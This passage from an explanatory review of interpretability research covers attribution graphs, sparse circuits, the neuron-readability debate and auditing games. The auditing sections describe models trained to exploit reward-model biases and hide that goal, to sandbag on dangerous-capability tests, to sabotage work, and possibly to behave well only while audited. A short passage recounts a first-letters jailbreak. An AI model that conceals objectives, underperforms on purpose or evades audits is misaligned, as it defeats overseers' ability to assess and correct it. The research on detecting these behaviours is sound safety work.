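The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When a graph works, an experienced person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting further checks. At that rate, tracing every token of a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, even if every graph worked.

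Many failures come from error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example from the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the answer back to the prompt, and the other 39% started in error nodes. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware in which the capitals and letters were scrambled. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal, which a safety team would particularly want to know.

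Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that attention moves but not why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because the name had followed "Aunt" before. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph led back to the letter B but left out how Haiku determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

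The graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature that stayed inactive. In one jailbreak, the user asked Haiku to put together the first letters of some words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku began to comply before it refused. The graph showed that Haiku had produced the letters separately, without first representing the whole word. But the graph didn't show why the features for refusing stayed mostly inactive once the word had appeared.

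Researchers would also like to find circuits that hold for more than one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none because of feature splitting, which seemed to get worse in larger dictionaries. They also calculated connections between features without reference to any prompt, but many of the strongest connections were between features that were never active together. The connections made sense when they looked only at features involved in addition. Arithmetic is an unusually easy case because they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In doing so, they found mistakes in the labels they had first written from ordinary text. For example, they had labeled the 6-and-9 feature as a feature for any sum ending in 5.

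Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. They think there is a very significant chance that it would miss the important computation, so a search that finds nothing would be very weak evidence of safety.

### The right answer by a different route

A replacement model can predict every output correctly and still work differently from the original model. Suppose that in the original, feature A activates feature B, and B promotes a certain word. If A and B always occur together in the training text, a transcoder can let A promote the word directly and still make perfect predictions on that text. Removing B from the original would then make the word less likely, but the replacement model would predict no change.

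Cross-layer transcoders make this more likely because they are meant to shorten long chains. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph could not show. If these features also reinforce each other in the real model, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

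To measure the problem, the researchers removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influences shown in the graph. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

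More than one explanation of a network's behaviour may pass the same tests. For example, a network that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is on might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both procedures always give the same answer. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks trained on logical functions like this one, which were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They suggest that this may not matter if an explanation only has to predict behaviour and let people change it. It matters more if someone wants to know whether a model reached an answer honestly, because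 two explanations that fit equally well could lead to different conclusions about that.

Researchers have described how language models add in more than one way. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, started from how models represent numbers and found evidence of a "clock" method, which tracks numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two accounts overlap, since the last digit is the remainder after division by 10. But some important features in Anthropic's graphs, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the clock description. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim that their features are the simplest way to divide up the computation.

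### Attention and new tools

Anthropic has since filled part of the gap left by frozen attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to study why a model attends where it does, and adds the results to attribution graphs. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the product of two vectors, one from each position. Each vector is roughly a sum of features, so the product can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the Aunt Sally example, a researcher would look for a pair that links the second "Aunt" to the name that followed the first. This is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 for a single pair of positions, and a model has many attention heads that each make their own comparison. The graphs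 also still have error nodes and depend on a substitute model.

Other researchers can now make their own graphs with open-source tools that Anthropic released for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and other organisations joined Anthropic in reproducing and extending the method, and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Each model still needs its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B with a larger dictionary.

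### Agents on live websites

Haiku's answers about Dallas and addition were a single token long, but an AI agent may read dozens of web pages and take many actions, each of which changes what it sees next. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla, for example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

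The researchers looked for the parts of the model responsible for the invented actions, and tried to correct these errors by strengthening some attention heads and weakening some MLPs. The best combination fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Another combination fixed 5.9% and spoiled 27.6%. No small set of parts seemed to be responsible for the errors.

The usual experiments were also hard to set up. To find where a model stores a fact, researchers can change "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" and see which activations switch the answer from Paris to Rome, but two steps in an agent's work rarely differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching pairs by removing the agent's correct choice from the list of actions, but the agent then invented an action only 38% of the time. The source of the information also varied, because in half of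 the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

A linear probe was more useful. Before the agent wrote anything, the probe could predict whether the agent would invent an action, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but ruined 7% of the valid ones. Much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, and the direction didn't explain why the agent made the mistake.

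Aghzal and colleagues tested one fairly small model and didn't use attribution graphs, so their results are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's method. In any case, the method would be hard to apply to long transcripts. With 235 active features per token, a 20,000-token transcript would have about 4.7 million feature nodes before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues can avoid building the full graph for a long prompt by exploring only the most influential nodes. The resulting graph would still explain only one token, and the decision that led to an agent's mistake may have been made several actions earlier.

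## Sparse circuits and the claim that neurons are readable

Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers through a substitute model because each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Two newer lines of work do without a substitute. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers published models trained to have few enough connections for people to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that most neurons in ordinary networks are already readable.

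### One weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so sparsity pushes training toward keeping each concept in one place.

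The team then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text in a program should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well. The nodes are neurons and channels, which are single entries in the vectors that the model's parts read and write. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. An automatic search froze as many nodes as it could at their average activation while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

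The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (the ordinary kind, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The circuits were also necessary. When the researchers froze a circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did badly, so it had no good backup route.

### Closing a string

The simplest published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It closes a string (a piece of quoted text) in code with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it.

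1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quote of either type.
2. Another neuron in the same layer becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
3. Much later, an attention head finds the opening quote. An attention head multiplies a "query" from the current position by a "key" from each earlier position, and copies more of the "value" from positions where the product is large. Here the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is always positive at the last token.
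4. The copied value raises the probability of a double quote if it is positive and of a single quote if it is negative.

Suppose the product of query and key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens. The head raises e to the power of each product and divides each result by their total, so the opening quote gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 98% of the attention. If the second neuron's value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.98 or −0.98, which is enough to tell the two apart.

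This explanation has no error nodes, and its weights are the model's own. It also shows why the head attends to the quote, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out. But it covers only one task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the network, so the other 32 presumably matter for something else. When the researchers checked the nodes on varied training text, only some kept a single meaning.

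### Counting brackets

In a harder task, the model must decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The model has a detector for opening brackets. An attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

Because the model averages over tokens, its result depends on the length of the text as well as the number of opening brackets. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, which the model correctly treats as nested, but the same two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, which is too low to count as nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did. They could also make it end a simple list with two closing brackets instead of one by putting unmatched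 opening brackets in a comment earlier in the code.

This is some of the strongest evidence in the paper, because the explanation predicted mistakes outside the examples used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so they may use a similar method, although different circuits can cause the same failure.

The published diagram of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. With these included, the circuit's parts have 1,500 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers thought it would be hard to trace such a circuit without examples of the task. They were less sure of their explanation for a third task, tracking whether a variable holds text or a set. They had chosen all three tasks because the tasks looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand.

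### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The team also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model whose method for one task researchers had struggled to explain, has 70 billion weights and is far behind current models. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train a readable frontier model this way or use the method to explain an existing one completely. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look in larger models for the patterns they find.

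Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model at each layer. When they changed the channel for quote type in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers. They point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach again relies on a substitute that may not match the original.

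OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says that the models are much smaller than frontier ones and that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted". The accompanying paper adds that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case better training methods would not help. A less demanding option would be to build a bridged model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and leave the rest unexplained.

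A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examines whether researchers can explain single weights. It tests one of OpenAI's sparse models and, for comparison, the small dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. The paper also counts zeros as trivially explained. In a model where only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, zeros make up 99.9% of the weights, so the share of non-zero weights explained is more informative than the share of all weights explained.

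### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things comes from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model. The neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped make it famous in a 2020 paper with Chris Olah. Anthropic (2023) used it to illustrate why neurons are not a natural unit to study. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* told beginners that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars shared.

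Researchers usually attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same, because superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

Cammarata proposes another reason in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026 and calls a "working hypothesis". When he looked at the old images again for what they had in common, he saw that the neuron was responding to a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

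People can find something in common between almost any two pictures if they try, so the V shape alone is not very convincing. Cammarata's better arguments concern a circuit in the 2020 paper in which a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs, as if stored there for later use. If so, later neurons should respond to that combination to recover the car. Cammarata now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

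He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no readable neurons in the last layer, but he considers 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the new version. He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, the smallest ones should mix unrelated concepts the most. Instead, he found that their neurons represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results, but it would be more convincing if people outside Goodfire had judged which neurons were readable.

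Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then learns related ones. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, concepts share neurons because they rarely occur together, so there would be no such chain to find. Elhage and colleagues showed that toy networks can learn superposition, but Cammarata claims that large networks mostly don't.

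### What counts as one meaning

Cammarata's most widely reported estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. The audit is preliminary, and he warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has several related jobs if the weak responses are counted. In small samples where he considered only strong activations, closer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

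In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The network had not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

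Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the standard is too loose. He said several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. But some surprising mixtures of inputs have an explanation that can be checked. Thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to web addresses in an encoded form that looks like gibberish. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr". Anyone can repeat that check, so it is better evidence than a resemblance between pictures.

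Nanda also worries that, even if every neuron had one meaning, labelling neurons individually wouldn't reveal what they do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so there are about 47 billion possible pairs. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He calls it "highly speculative" that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

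Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it gains if people believe models are readable. But Cammarata is arguing against a view he helped establish. Some praise went much further than the evidence. Before Goodfire had published its technical paper, an anonymous OpenAI employee suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history.

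### Telling a tangled network from a poor method

If a researcher can't explain a neuron, either the network is tangled or the method is poor. If the method is poor, better tools applied to the same network should produce labels that predict how its neurons respond to new text and what happens when someone switches them off. Those labels should also predict better than labels for random directions, a test on which sparse autoencoders did worse than expected. If the network is tangled, labels for single neurons should keep failing however good the tools become, and later layers should use combinations of neurons to recover concepts that no single neuron represents.

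Splitting a neuron into cleaner pieces does not settle whether neurons are readable. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons in the image model that Cammarata studied. But autoencoders also split single concepts. Anthropic's largest dictionary, for example, had eleven features for San Francisco. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models, so the open question is how common each is.

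On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this a modest effect and concentrate on the strong activations that remain. However, small increases in loss can hide larger losses of ability, as OpenAI found when it converted GPT-4's loss into computing power.

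AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and used these predictions in its place, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage they could have repaired. New text written from the descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

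These are much better tests than asking whether a label sounds right, and they support the view that earlier methods were poor. They are less informative about exactly what a neuron responds to. A description of the *Titanic* neuron can easily distinguish a passage about the ship from random text, but less easily from a passage about another ship. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", including one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. This position is more cautious than the essay's title.

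Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published a second test on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines both what activates neurons and how they affect the output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the Gospel of John. These topics have little to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

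In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is partly a different question from Cammarata's, because the John neuron has one meaning judged by its output but at least two judged by its input. Explaining why the model wrote "John" requires the output description, but anyone using the neuron to detect password cracking needs to know that the Gospel also activates it.

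Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. So even if a dense network's neurons are readable, its computations can still be spread over far more neurons and connections than those of OpenAI's sparse models, and researchers still have to work out how the parts combine.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had shown a similar pattern. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model.

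## Searching for goals planted in a model

Scoring a search for hidden flaws requires knowing which flaws are there. Researchers can therefore train a model to have a particular flaw and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. They call the model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that such games usually measure a tool by its uplift, or how much better an auditor does with the tool than without it.

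### Anthropic's game of March 2025

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. Reward models have biases, which means that some features of an answer raise its score without making it better. The researchers gave their model the hidden objective of exploiting these biases.

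Marks and colleagues planted the objective in three stages of training. When Anthropic later repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, it began with synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases. These documents weren't in a chat format, because this stage was meant to resemble a model's early training, which is mostly on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal its objective from people who tried to extract it. A model that had only memorised a few habits would have been a poor substitute for one with a goal, but according to *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, the Llama version pursued the objective in situations outside its training and hid it from automated questioning.

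*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found its planted objective. The teams had several techniques available. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) partly credits sparse autoencoders for the success, because they let auditors see which features were active. Amodei cited this exercise in April 2025 and added that researchers still had to scale up the methods.

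Four teams and one model are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. The same people can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described getting around this by giving the game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like.

The agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic concluded that interpretability and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were both key to success. In one example, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled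 water too often, then confirmed the guess by talking to the model.

The result with agents is better evidence of what interpretability contributed than the result with human teams, but the scores may be too high because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent. The agents also failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so the tools that helped them may not be the ones that help people most.

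Anthropic also tested an agent that held hundreds of conversations with a model and looked for anything worrying. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. A reader pointed out that the missed behaviours included deliberately poor research and faked solutions to programming tests, which the reader considered among the most dangerous.

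### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

An auditing game with one model can't show whether a tool can find other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

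The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, helped most. One of them, text completion, has the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format. It raised the success rate to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Two similar tools, which make the model write the user's next message or begin its answer with chosen words, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, none of the three did better than chat alone, so most of the gain came from using the helper.

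The white-box tools, which use a model's internals, were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of a model into words as if they had come from the last layer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How useful the white-box tools were depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model.

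| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average of five white-box tools | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point of chat alone | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

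Part of the black-box tools' lead comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may reproduce those documents when it continues raw text. The lead nearly disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations.

Interpretability tools helped more in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoders showed features about regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two black-box tools, and no white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

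An auditor can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. When the agent audited a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming tasks, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some tools misled the agent. Steering meant to make models honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time when using it. AuditBench therefore measures a tool and an auditor together, and a more capable agent might learn more from the same activations.

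### An audit that failed

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, or concealing abilities during a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could reach users with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and three were harmless. The people who made the models were trying to defeat the auditors.

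The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging. The only model they judged fit to deploy was one of the two that sandbagged. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, compared with an average of two and a half from tossing a coin for each model.

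Linear probes did better than the auditors' other methods in the first round. A probe for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but it also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it. Taylor and colleagues think the predictions would have been somewhat better if the auditors had relied on the probe. Sparse autoencoders showed some promise afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

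Training was more useful than either. Training a sandbagging model on one correct worked example from a test always restored its full performance on that test. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer could still use such training to remove sandbagging without first finding out whether a model is doing it. Taylor and colleagues caution that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than the kind a model adopts in pursuit of a goal.

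An auditing game at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to read the results. He classified all five models correctly. The audit tested behaviour and didn't use interpretability. Although Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, the agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among thousands of transcripts showing milder misbehaviour.

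### Whether planted flaws are easier to read

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on data that is almost entirely about that flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small and interpretable part of the model, so their targets may be easier to audit than models whose flaws arose in ordinary training. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues supports this concern. They averaged the difference between a model's activations before and after such training. When they added more of that difference to the model's activations during unrelated conversations, the model often revealed what they had planted.

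Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the quirk appeared about equally often. Interpretability scores still differed greatly among the seven versions, so the scores depend on more than the quirk and its strength.

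On average, activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate was 10.8% for the most realistic method of planting a quirk, which mixed it into one stage of the developer's original training data. The researchers also trained "student" models of a different type on answers from models that already had the quirk, and the average for these students was 16.3%. They suggest that the students were harder to read because those answers were more natural in style than the data normally used to plant quirks.

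There is no simple way to correct for this. Mixing the quirk data with an equal amount of unrelated text should make the training more realistic, but across eight comparisons it made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two and about the same in four. The strongest results also generally required comparing the model with a copy from before it was trained to have the quirk. A company has earlier versions of its own models, but they differ from the latest one in far more than a single quirk. These experiments all used models with around a billion weights, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models.

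Planting a flaw can also make a model harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that some published model organisms had damage unrelated to the intended flaw. In one collection, the models' chat scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This doesn't prove that the damage caused the difference, but a tool could look worse than it is because the test model is damaged.

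Wang and colleagues propose checking each model organism for such damage and then moving its weights part of the way back to the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(planted)

Setting q to 1 keeps the flaw at full strength and setting it to 0 removes it, so the researcher looks for a value in between that keeps both the flaw and the model's general abilities.

Another reply is to let the flaw develop by itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends model organisms whose flaw appears in a way that could plausibly happen in real training. Its example is misalignment that emerges when a model learns to exploit loopholes to earn rewards. If the flaw develops roughly as it would in real training, the model's internal representation of it should be roughly the same too. This seems the most promising answer, although researchers have to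 guess how a future model might go wrong and have less control over what flaw results.

Taylor and colleagues point out that some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. They trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its chain of thought. It might also adapt to the auditors' efforts, which the planted models couldn't do. Because planted flaws can differ from natural ones, it is uncertain how well the results of either the failed audit or the successful ones apply to natural flaws.

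### Auditors who expect a flaw

In AuditBench, the agent is told to identify the planted behaviour, so it never has to decide whether there is one. It can also make nine wrong guesses without losing a point. An auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether the model has a serious flaw, and a report with nine false suspicions could waste weeks of work or lead the company to ignore a tenth that is correct.

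The two games with five models removed some of this advantage by including harmless models. Including them also tests whether auditors raise false alarms. In their first round, the UK auditors did so for every harmless model. Bowman gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur, despite some worrying transcripts. But he knew the game was about sabotage, and an auditor with no particular flaw in mind has much more to search.

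A real auditor has some advantages over a player in an auditing game. A company can spend more than two hours on a suspicious transcript and bring in people who know how it trained the model. The UK auditors ran out of time before they could train on all the tests, and Taylor and colleagues think a few more experiments would probably have caught the second sandbagging model.

### What a clean result is worth

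Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that its new model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit misses a fraction m of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has one is now

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

AuditBench's results give widely varying values for m, the chance that a tool misses a flaw. On the easiest models, the best tool missed 13.4% of the planted behaviours. On the hardest, tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, so they missed about 78%. If p, the probability before testing that a model has a flaw, is 10%, a clean result reduces it to about 1.5% in the first case and only to 8% in the second. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw a natural one would resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

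The games with five models are too small to give a useful miss rate, as Taylor and colleagues say of their own. Anthropic's audit caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that missed 63% of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. Researchers would need to catch all of about 300 different saboteurs to show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than 1%. AI agents make a test of that size conceivable, but it would measure the miss rate only for saboteurs like those in the test.

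A company can partly avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. This is easier to support than a claim that the model has no hidden goals. They expect subtle sabotage to be much harder to catch, because a single bad piece of work can look like an honest mistake. They also warn that a model might recognise the audit and behave well until it is over.

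## Reading unspoken concepts with the Jacobian lens

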